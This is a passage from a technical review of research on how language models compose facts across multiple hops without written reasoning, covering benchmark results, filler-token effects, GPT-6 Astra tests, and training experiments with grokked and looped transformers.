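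The protection against shortcuts is weaker for some questions. One asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union, which is West Virginia. An encyclopedia article about West Virginia probably gives both its position and its motto, so a model could have linked the two directly. SOCRATES would have excluded such a pair because its creators searched training text, whereas Greenblatt relied on his choice of subjects. He also used only a small set of templates, so the results may not extend to other kinds of facts.

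The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly without written reasoning:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models weren't always better; Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

Greenblatt checked the questions with Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single hops right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Its difficulty was therefore in combining the facts without written reasoning. GPT-4 may have lacked some of the facts, which could explain part of its low score.

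How familiar the facts are also matters. On a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, which Greenblatt tentatively attributes to Gemini's unusually good recall of award winners, who don't appear in this easier set.

In another experiment, Greenblatt asked models to add two facts, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these questions correctly, but only 7.3% when asked to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that can hardly explain such large drops. These models can easily name an element when the question gives its atomic number. They could recall and add two facts, but often couldn't use the sum to look up a third.

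This fits Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that a model may represent a result differently when it is about to write the result than when it reads it. It also fits the simpler explanation that the model computes the total too late for the remaining layers to use.

### What filler tokens add

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini in the table come from prompts with filler tokens, which carry no information about the answer. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler.

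Filler text is fixed in advance, so unlike a chain of thought, it can't state the bridge entity. But the model runs all its layers on every filler token and can attend to the results when it answers. This allows more parallel computation without making the network deeper. A result computed in layer 30 at one filler token is available only to higher layers at later tokens, whereas a written bridge entity goes back in at the bottom layer.

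Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied what happens at these positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. One of their two-hop questions asks for the last letter of the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on such questions from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as we would expect, because the model had not yet read the question.

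To see what the models computed, the researchers applied the logit lens to questions that require adding two facts. The first fact was clearest at the early filler positions and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the answer wrong, both facts were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

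Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the answer depended on the filler positions. For questions that add a given number to one recalled fact, they copied DeepSeek's stored states for the filler tokens from one question into another. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. This shows that the model uses information stored at the filler positions. They ran this test on addition and on systems of equations, but not on the two-hop letter questions.

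In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order with or without filler, but filler spread them over more tokens. With a chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to give the ordinary single pass more space rather than let the model carry out a hidden version of written reasoning.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores are also less certain because Google provides no setting that turns off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of each reply so that the model would go straight to the answer, and he marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. The service he used to access the model could have hidden some reasoning from him, but he puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10%. Gemini still did no better than chance on four-hop questions, which written reasoning would have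 made much easier. The unusual set-up may also have lowered its scores.

### The same chains from memory and from the prompt

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. For one of their two tests, they chose 30 Wikidata relations that have a single value, such as director, founder, father and birth year. They followed these relations at random between popular entities to make chains of one to six hops, and kept 200 chains of each length.

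They removed chains that a model might answer without composing the facts. In a chain A → B → C → D, Wikidata must not directly link A to C, B to D or A to D. No entity's name may contain the name of a later one, which excludes cases like "University of Washington".

This filter checks a database, so it can miss shortcuts that models learn from text. For example, one of the paper's two-hop questions asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws* (Steven Spielberg, born in 1946). Wikidata probably doesn't link the film directly to 1946, but many web pages must mention both. Detkov and colleagues also don't report asking the questions without the head entity, so models could have guessed some correct answers from the relation alone.

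They gave models the facts in three ways:

- **Memory only.** The prompt contains just the question. A chain counts only if the model can answer each of its one-hop questions.
- **Prompt only.** The prompt states all the facts but gives every entity an invented name. It also contains 16 decoy chains with the same relations.
- **Both.** The prompt states the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains.

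The paper gives detailed results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron. From memory, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. With invented names in the prompt, all three correctly answered 100% of two-hop questions and at least 94% of three-hop questions.

Shortcuts can't easily explain the result with invented names. A made-up name was not linked to any answer in training, and the decoys supply 16 other answers of the same kind. A model choosing at random among the 17 would be right about 6% of the time. These models can clearly carry out two hops in a single pass when the facts are in the prompt, so their failures from memory probably have more to do with recalling each fact in time and in a usable form.

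Accuracy fell on longer chains even with the facts supplied. Kimi's went from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, while the other two models fell to chance. If Kimi had the same small chance of error at every hop, 99% at three hops would imply almost 99% at four. The steep drop looks more like a model running out of layers, although Detkov and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to check.

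The three models did much better with real names in the prompt, scoring 36–71% at six hops, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. A model with both sources can recall a fact it fails to find in the prompt, or find one it fails to recall. But real names also make head-answer shortcuts possible again. With only 17 chains to choose from, a model could pick out the right answer using even a weak association with the first entity.

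### When two hops in the prompt are still hard

The other test from Detkov and colleagues shows that supplying the facts doesn't always make two hops easy. They listed the connections in a random network of 50–60 nodes with two-letter labels and asked for a node exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour correctly 99–100% of the time, but a node two steps away only 9–40% of the time. The other 12 models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

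The lower of these scores is about what random guessing would achieve. Each node has three connections on average, so roughly one node in seven is exactly two steps away, and a random guess would be right about 14% of the time.

This task is difficult partly because it requires more than two lookups. A name and a relation lead to exactly one next name in the Wikidata chains, while a node in the network leads to several others. The model also has to reject any that connect directly to the starting node.

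The question in *Physics of Language Models* has no such complication, and small models still failed it. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that a fourth person was born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the fourth person's birth year. Because the names and years are random, models can't rely on a link learned in training, so the main alternative to composition is guessing among the three years (33.3% accuracy).

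Models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters stayed close to that level after training on a trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, which is weak evidence of composition. A model would score 50% if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest, since ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. It would also score 50% if it never followed the link but always ruled out one wrong year and guessed between the other two.

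The models could read the facts they failed to combine. When the prompt stated five birth years and the question asked for one of them directly, every model scored at least 99% without background text. Accuracy fell when one link between two people was added.

These were base models, which had only been pretrained. Kimi K2 is a very different system, with about a trillion parameters and further training after pretraining, so its perfect score on two-hop chains doesn't conflict with this result.

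### GPT-6 Astra

The largest gains without written reasoning come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Early estimates suggested that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve problems that take people about 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. Subramani (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*) at first suspected that the test problems were in Astra's training data, so he wrote 24 prompts of his own, mostly multi-hop questions. He used them to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

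He told both models to give the answer immediately and collected 540 responses from each. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any response. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

In one group of questions, the model has to find the inventor whose name a capital city's international airport bears, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The versions differ only in how they identify the capital, which is always Belgrade:

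| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Through the longest river that flows through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Through the longest river in Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

All four versions have the same answer, so they can help detect a shortcut. Few international airports are named after inventors, so a model could guess the inventor without working out the capital. If Astra had relied on that guess, changing the description of the capital should have made little difference, but Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20%. The guess might still account for some of the right answers to the longest version. The difference between the Danube and Ulm versions is small enough to be chance, since Subramani sampled each 50 times.

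Another question required the models to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra got it right every time and Sol never did. The obvious default, Einstein, is wrong, so a relation-answer shortcut wouldn't have helped.

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle at most roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Astra failed completely at decoding a short cipher. Subramani describes the study as unsystematic. He picked the questions himself, did not check them against training text, and warns that the hop counts in his charts may be off by one.

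*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a larger test called "n-hop lookup", with 1,000 questions and chains of up to ten hops. Astra scored 100%, so the test doesn't show where its limit is. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The word "lookup" suggests that the prompt supplies the facts, which would make these results more comparable to Kimi's results with invented names than to results on questions answered from memory.

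It is unclear why Astra improved so much. Subramani thinks Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, and suspects that looping helps by giving the model repeated chances to retrieve facts from its lower layers. He says OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, but he finds that explanation unconvincing without a specific mechanism.

The AI researcher Raschka thinks the press report that described Astra as looped may have misunderstood the method. He also points out that a larger ordinary model would do more computation before each token. Comparing Astra with Sol can't separate these explanations, because the two models may differ in size and training as well as architecture.

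### Why the scores don't fit on one scale

| Test | Where the facts are | Shortcuts blocked | Shortcuts left open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Weights | Default answers; direct links between unrelated subjects | Direct links within one subject, such as a state's number and motto | Best model: 60% at two hops, 34% at three |
| Detkov and colleagues, memory | Weights | Pairs that Wikidata links; names that contain a later entity | Pairs that occur together in text; default answers | 37–64% at two hops, at most 12% from four |
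| Detkov and colleagues, invented names | Prompt | Links from training; default answers | A random pick among 17 chains | 100% at two hops, 4–29% at six |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Prompt | Links from training | A guess among three years | About 50% for the largest transformers, near 33% for the rest |
| Subramani | Weights | Published test questions in the training data | Default answers and partial clues in some questions | Astra about four or five hops, Sol two or three |

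The percentages in the last column have different denominators. For chains from memory, Detkov and colleagues count only those in which the model knows every fact, while Greenblatt counts every question. Suppose a model knows each fact with probability 0.8 and composes half of the pairs it knows. It would score 50% by Detkov and colleagues' method and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32% by Greenblatt's.

Hops also vary in how much work they involve. Greenblatt's question about the Nobel laureate in the year equal to 1900 plus an atomic number includes an addition that he doesn't count as a hop, and Subramani's questions include counting letters. The type of bridge entity matters too, and SOCRATES scores are low overall mainly because nearly all its questions use a year as the bridge entity. The models that scored zero on invented facts had learned those facts in fine-tuning, which none of the tests in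 the table involve.

Prompting also affects results. Greenblatt's three-hop figure for Gemini nearly doubles with filler tokens, so comparing one model with filler to another without it could easily reverse their order.

Comparisons within a single test are safer. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-4 on the same questions, and Astra beat Sol on the same prompts. *ImplicitHop*'s comparison between facts recalled from memory and facts given in the prompt is also informative, because the same models answered chains of the same length. That comparison would be cleaner if each model had been scored on the same chains in both conditions, but the memory score leaves out every chain with a fact that the model didn't know.

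## What training makes a model compose facts instead of memorising answers?

Developers rarely publish what they trained a commercial model on, so it is hard to tell which part of the training made models like Gemini or Astra better at composing facts. Researchers who study training mostly train small transformers on invented facts, which lets them control how often each fact appears and whether it appears in a two-hop question.

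In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated a random network of 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities, which gave them 40,000 one-hop facts. They set 5% of these aside and combined the other 95% into two-hop facts. They then trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 one-hop facts and a random selection of the two-hop facts.

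Wang and colleagues tested the model on two kinds of held-out question. Some combined facts that had appeared in two-hop training examples. The rest combined facts from the 5%, which the model had seen only on their own.

With 7.2 two-hop facts for every one-hop fact, the model got more than 99% of its training data right after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on the new combinations never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and that accuracy rose to almost 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on the unpractised facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

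### Why training past a perfect score can help

Wang and colleagues explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, or parts of the network that do a particular job. The memorising circuit stores every two-hop answer separately. The composing circuit looks up the bridge entity in the lower layers and the second fact in the upper layers. Both fit the training data, but they have to store very different amounts:

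- The memorising circuit needs 40,000 one-hop facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers.
- The composing circuit needs 40,000 one-hop facts and a second copy of at most 38,000 of them.

The memorising circuit forms first because each answer it stores reduces the loss immediately. But training continues after the model answers every training question correctly, and weight decay then gradually favours the composing circuit, which stores less. Stronger weight decay made the shift happen sooner, as this explanation predicts. The models presumably also had enough spare capacity to build the composing circuit alongside the memorising one, unlike the small models that Johnston and colleagues found kept relying on memorised answers.

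Measurements inside the model support this account. Using the logit lens, Wang and colleagues found the bridge entity in layer 5 as soon as the model had fitted its training data. They also replaced that hidden state with one from a run with a different first relation. This rarely changed the answer when the model had just fitted its training data, but did so much more often after the long training. The model could identify the bridge entity well before its answers depended on it, and a probe alone would not have shown the difference.

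### How many two-hop examples a model needs

Raising the ratio of two-hop examples to one-hop facts shortened the delay. At 18 to 1, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Changing the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data matters here, not its size.

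Coverage, the share of all possible combinations included, could also explain this result. Each bridge entity has about 19 usable second facts, so the ratio can't go above about 19. A ratio of 7.2 covers 38% of the combinations, and a ratio of 18 covers 95%. Adding entities changes neither the ratio nor the coverage, so the experiment can't show which one is responsible.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the question to longer chains. They arranged 500 invented people in five levels and gave each person 20 relations, such as "instructor", to people in the next level. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture on everyone's one-hop facts and on questions about people in the bottom level, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The table gives the smallest training set they tried that produced more than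 80% accuracy on held-out questions:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Each extra hop took ten times as many examples. These thresholds are rough because Yao and colleagues tried only a few dataset sizes, with nothing between 1 million and 2 million four-hop questions, for example, and nothing below 20,000 two-hop ones. On a smaller set with 10 relations, three hops took 5 times as many examples as two, and four hops took 20 times as many.

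They attribute the growth to the number of possible relation sequences, not the number of facts in a chain. When they tested this by allowing only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 examples were enough. But this change also allows a shortcut. If every question about Jennifer begins with "instructor" and then "teacher", the first two hops always lead to the same person. The model can learn a direct link from Jennifer to that person and do only the last two hops properly. So the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn a real four-hop chain from so little data when there are few relations.

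The order of the examples also matters. Yao and colleagues used a curriculum, training first on two-hop questions, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones. The model then needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing in the same short questions from the start helped only a little. Their explanation is that the lookup for the first hop forms in the lower layers during the first stage, and later stages build on it. A model trained on everything at once has to learn the whole chain together. The 100,000 figure leaves out the shorter questions, so the saving is smaller than it looks, but the comparison with mixed training is fair because both used the same data for the same number of steps.

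Yao and colleagues checked whether the model trained on 2 million four-hop questions used the intermediate entities. They paired questions that differed in only one of these entities and copied hidden states from the model's run on one question into its run on the other. The effect of changing an entity was largest in layer 1 for the first intermediate entity, in layers 2 and 3 for the second, and in higher layers for later ones. This is good causal evidence that the model worked through the chain one hop at a time.

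They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of layers L has to satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

for k hops, where p is the number of bits of precision, d is the width of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the head entity. With 16-bit precision, the denominator for this GPT-2 is about 1.2 million, so for four hops the formula requires only a tiny fraction of one layer. It shows that depth must eventually grow with the number of hops, but it can't explain why this model used a different layer for each one.

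Pretrained GPT-2 and versions with up to 770 million parameters still needed more data. All the questions came from templates about invented people.

### Facts that never appear in two-hop examples

More examples and better ordering help with new combinations of practised facts. They don't solve the harder problem in Wang and colleagues' results, where a model knows a fact but has never used it in a two-hop question.

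Wang and colleagues found that the first hop still worked on these questions. Layer 5 contained both the bridge entity and the second relation, as it did for practised facts. The second hop failed because the upper layers had no copy of the fact, and nothing in training had rewarded the model for storing one there.

Wang and colleagues found support for this explanation when they trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for instance by age. The model can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. After long training, it could compare entities using facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. A transformer can therefore reason with a fact it hasn't practised using, provided it doesn't need a second copy of that fact.

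### Writing out the bridge entity

With a chain of thought, the second hop becomes an ordinary one-hop lookup. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, measured how much this helps with facts that a model hasn't used in two-hop training questions. They divided 1,000 invented entities into groups of 900 and 100, and trained 12-layer transformers on one-hop facts about both groups but two-hop questions about only the larger group. One model learned to give the answer immediately, while another learned to write the bridge entity first.

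On two-hop questions about the smaller group, the first model scored 0% and the second scored 100%. The second model needed only about 3,000 training steps and also scored 100% on three-hop questions. Pengmei and colleagues had removed every question whose head entity and answer were connected by a shorter route, so neither model could answer from a stored one-hop fact.

The second model did better than Johnston and colleagues' models, which could also write out the bridge entity but always failed when the head entity was missing from two-hop training. It's not clear why.

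Pengmei and colleagues also traced which hidden states mattered for the second model's answers. They found a clear sequence of important states in the middle and upper layers, which suggests that the model uses the written text step by step. A more direct test would be to replace the written bridge entity with another and check whether the answer changes to match.

This check is useful because a model can write steps that its answer doesn't depend on. In two other tasks, comparing and sorting numerical values, Pengmei and colleagues found a period early in training when models often gave the right answer after incorrect steps, which they interpret as a temporary shortcut. Their measure probably exaggerates the shortcut. If a model has to name the tallest of three people and writes the wrong height for the shortest, it can still follow its own steps to the right answer. In sorting, the models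 also got partial credit for the answer but not for the full sequence. Pengmei and colleagues did not report this measure for two-hop questions.

Writing out intermediate results doesn't help with every task. In another task, the model had to find the one entity that met two or three conditions. It usually correctly listed the entities that met each condition, but almost never picked the one that appeared in every list. All these tasks used invented symbols. Training on written steps also doesn't teach a model to answer without writing the steps out.

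### Memorising one-hop facts first

A model can't compose facts that it recalls unreliably, so another approach is to make it memorise the one-hop facts before teaching it to use them. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tried this with eight pretrained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They first made each model memorise invented pairs joined by a meaningless symbol, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned it on some of the same pairs with a real question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

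The models learned to treat the symbol as if it meant "mother", and could then answer questions about pairs that had appeared only with the symbol. This worked better when the models had trained on the pairs more times. Wu and colleagues ran a test with 100 invented facts about authors, fine-tuning on 50 of them for a single pass and then asking about all 100 in new wordings. Accuracy was 35% if the model had first gone through the pairs 3 times, 89% after 6 and 98% after 10.

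These are one-hop results. Wu and colleagues also taught the models pairs of facts that could be combined, such as who someone's mother is and where she studied, but they call their evidence that drilling improves reasoning preliminary. They analysed the models' internals to see how the symbol came to resemble the real questions, which can't show whether a model used a bridge entity.

Reliable recall may not be enough for a model to compose facts. The model that Zhang, Li and Wu trained on narrative text recalled every fact but usually failed to combine them. Feng and colleagues' experiment with invented verbs is better evidence that the order of learning matters for composition.

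### Using the same layers for both hops

If the upper layers lack a copy of a fact, the model could run the lower layers again. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the first four and last four layers the same weights, so that every fact stored in one half was also available in the other. With 12.6 two-hop facts per one-hop fact, the model learned to answer questions about unpractised facts, though much more slowly than it learned new combinations of practised ones. They report only accuracy, so this result doesn't directly show that the model used the bridge entity.

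*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* describes conditions in which sharing layers isn't enough to make a model compose facts. Its training data covers two separate groups of 500 invented entities. The models learn 5,000 one-hop facts about each group, but see two-hop sentences only about group A. The hard test uses two-hop questions about group B. A plain looped model, which runs the same four layers twice, never got more than 1.2% of these questions right when trained with two two-hop sentences for each group A fact.

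Doubling the number of two-hop sentences let the looped model, when trained only to predict answers, answer held-out questions about group A perfectly, but it still failed on group B. The paper notes that Kohli and colleagues succeeded with a looped model at a ratio of about 6.8 two-hop facts per one-hop fact. Together with Wang and colleagues' ratio of 12.6, this suggests that plain looped models need a ratio above four. But the experiments differ in other ways, and none of them set out to find the minimum.

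The paper introduces a family of looped models called Baton, which can work with just two passes. After the first pass, a Baton model converts its prediction of the bridge entity into the embedding it would receive if the entity's name were in the text. The second pass starts from that embedding. This is similar to writing the name down and reading it again, but without producing any text.

The form of the bridge entity was crucial. In one experiment, the second pass received the unconverted hidden state. The first pass still identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the group B questions, but the model answered at most 3% of them correctly. It still answered most group A questions correctly. This result is the most direct support so far for Balesni and colleagues' idea that a model writes and reads an entity in different forms.

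Feeding predictions back into the model can also create a new shortcut. DiscoLoop, an earlier looped design, feeds back the first-pass prediction for every token, including the answer. In the paper's experiments, DiscoLoop memorised the training answers in its first pass and copied them in its second. Replacing the fed-back answer with a wrong entity made the model give that entity for 99% of the training questions, while replacing the fed-back bridge entity had almost no effect.

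They then blocked the feedback at the answer only. In two runs, the model answered 97% and 100% of the group B questions correctly. When the researchers swapped in a different bridge entity, the answer changed to match it in 94% and 99% of cases, which is very strong evidence that the model used the bridge entity. DiscoLoop got almost perfect results without blocking anything, and this remains unexplained.

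### Predicting every word

Wang and colleagues trained their models only to predict the answer to each question or fact. Language models learn to predict every token, and *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* compares the two. The table gives average accuracy on group B, at its peak and at the end of training:

| Model | Trained on answers only (peak → end) | Trained on every token (peak → end) |
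|---|---|---|
| Plain looped model | about 0% | about 0% |
| Baton-H | 100% → 99% | 0% → 0% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% → 99% | 78% → 49% |

Baton-H fails because it has to do two things at the same position in the sentence. After "Bob's mother's", the model has enough information to identify Bob's mother, and Baton-H has to pass her identity to the second loop. But training on every token also teaches it to predict the next word here, which is a relation such as "birthplace" or "boss". When the researchers removed this one prediction from the training objective, average accuracy on group B peaked at 93% but later fell to 6%.

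Baton-Q₀ avoids the conflict by finding the bridge entity in a separate set of hidden states that never have to predict text. It learns to answer group B questions but then gets worse, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the run. Longer training can therefore undo composition, even though it produced composition in Wang and colleagues' models.

At the end of training, Baton-Q₀ still recalled every one-hop fact about group B and usually found the right bridge entity. Giving it the correct bridge entity raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the lost accuracy came from the second hop.

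Part of the decline seems to come from the randomness of the next word. When several words can follow the same beginning, each training sentence shows only one, so different sentences push the model towards different words. The researchers replaced that single word with all the words that followed the same beginning in the training data, weighted by frequency, and average final accuracy rose from 49% to 73%. These targets still reward the model for memorising which words happened to follow which. Idealised frequencies that treated both groups alike removed that reward but brought no further gain, and accuracy ended at 58%. Leaving out only the prediction of the second relation kept accuracy at 99% with the idealised targets, but raised final accuracy only to 61% with ordinary training text.

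The paper uses these changes to diagnose the problem and doesn't offer them as training methods. They rely on knowing exactly where in each sentence the bridge entity has been described, which is easy with one fixed template but hard in ordinary text. Adding more two-hop sentences didn't prevent the decline. With twice as many, final accuracy averaged 29% over four runs, compared with 52% with the original number, although individual runs varied a lot. The models had only 3 to 7 million parameters, so it's an open question whether large language models lose the ability in the same way.

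Yao and colleagues also trained on every token, and their models reached 100%. They tested only practised facts, which is easier, but word order may also have helped. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the model can't identify the instructor, who is the bridge entity, until it reaches "Jennifer". The only words left to predict before the answer are then the same in every question. In "Jennifer's instructor's teacher", the model has to predict an uncertain word as soon as it can identify the instructor. Training the same model on both versions would show how much of the difficulty comes from the phrasing.
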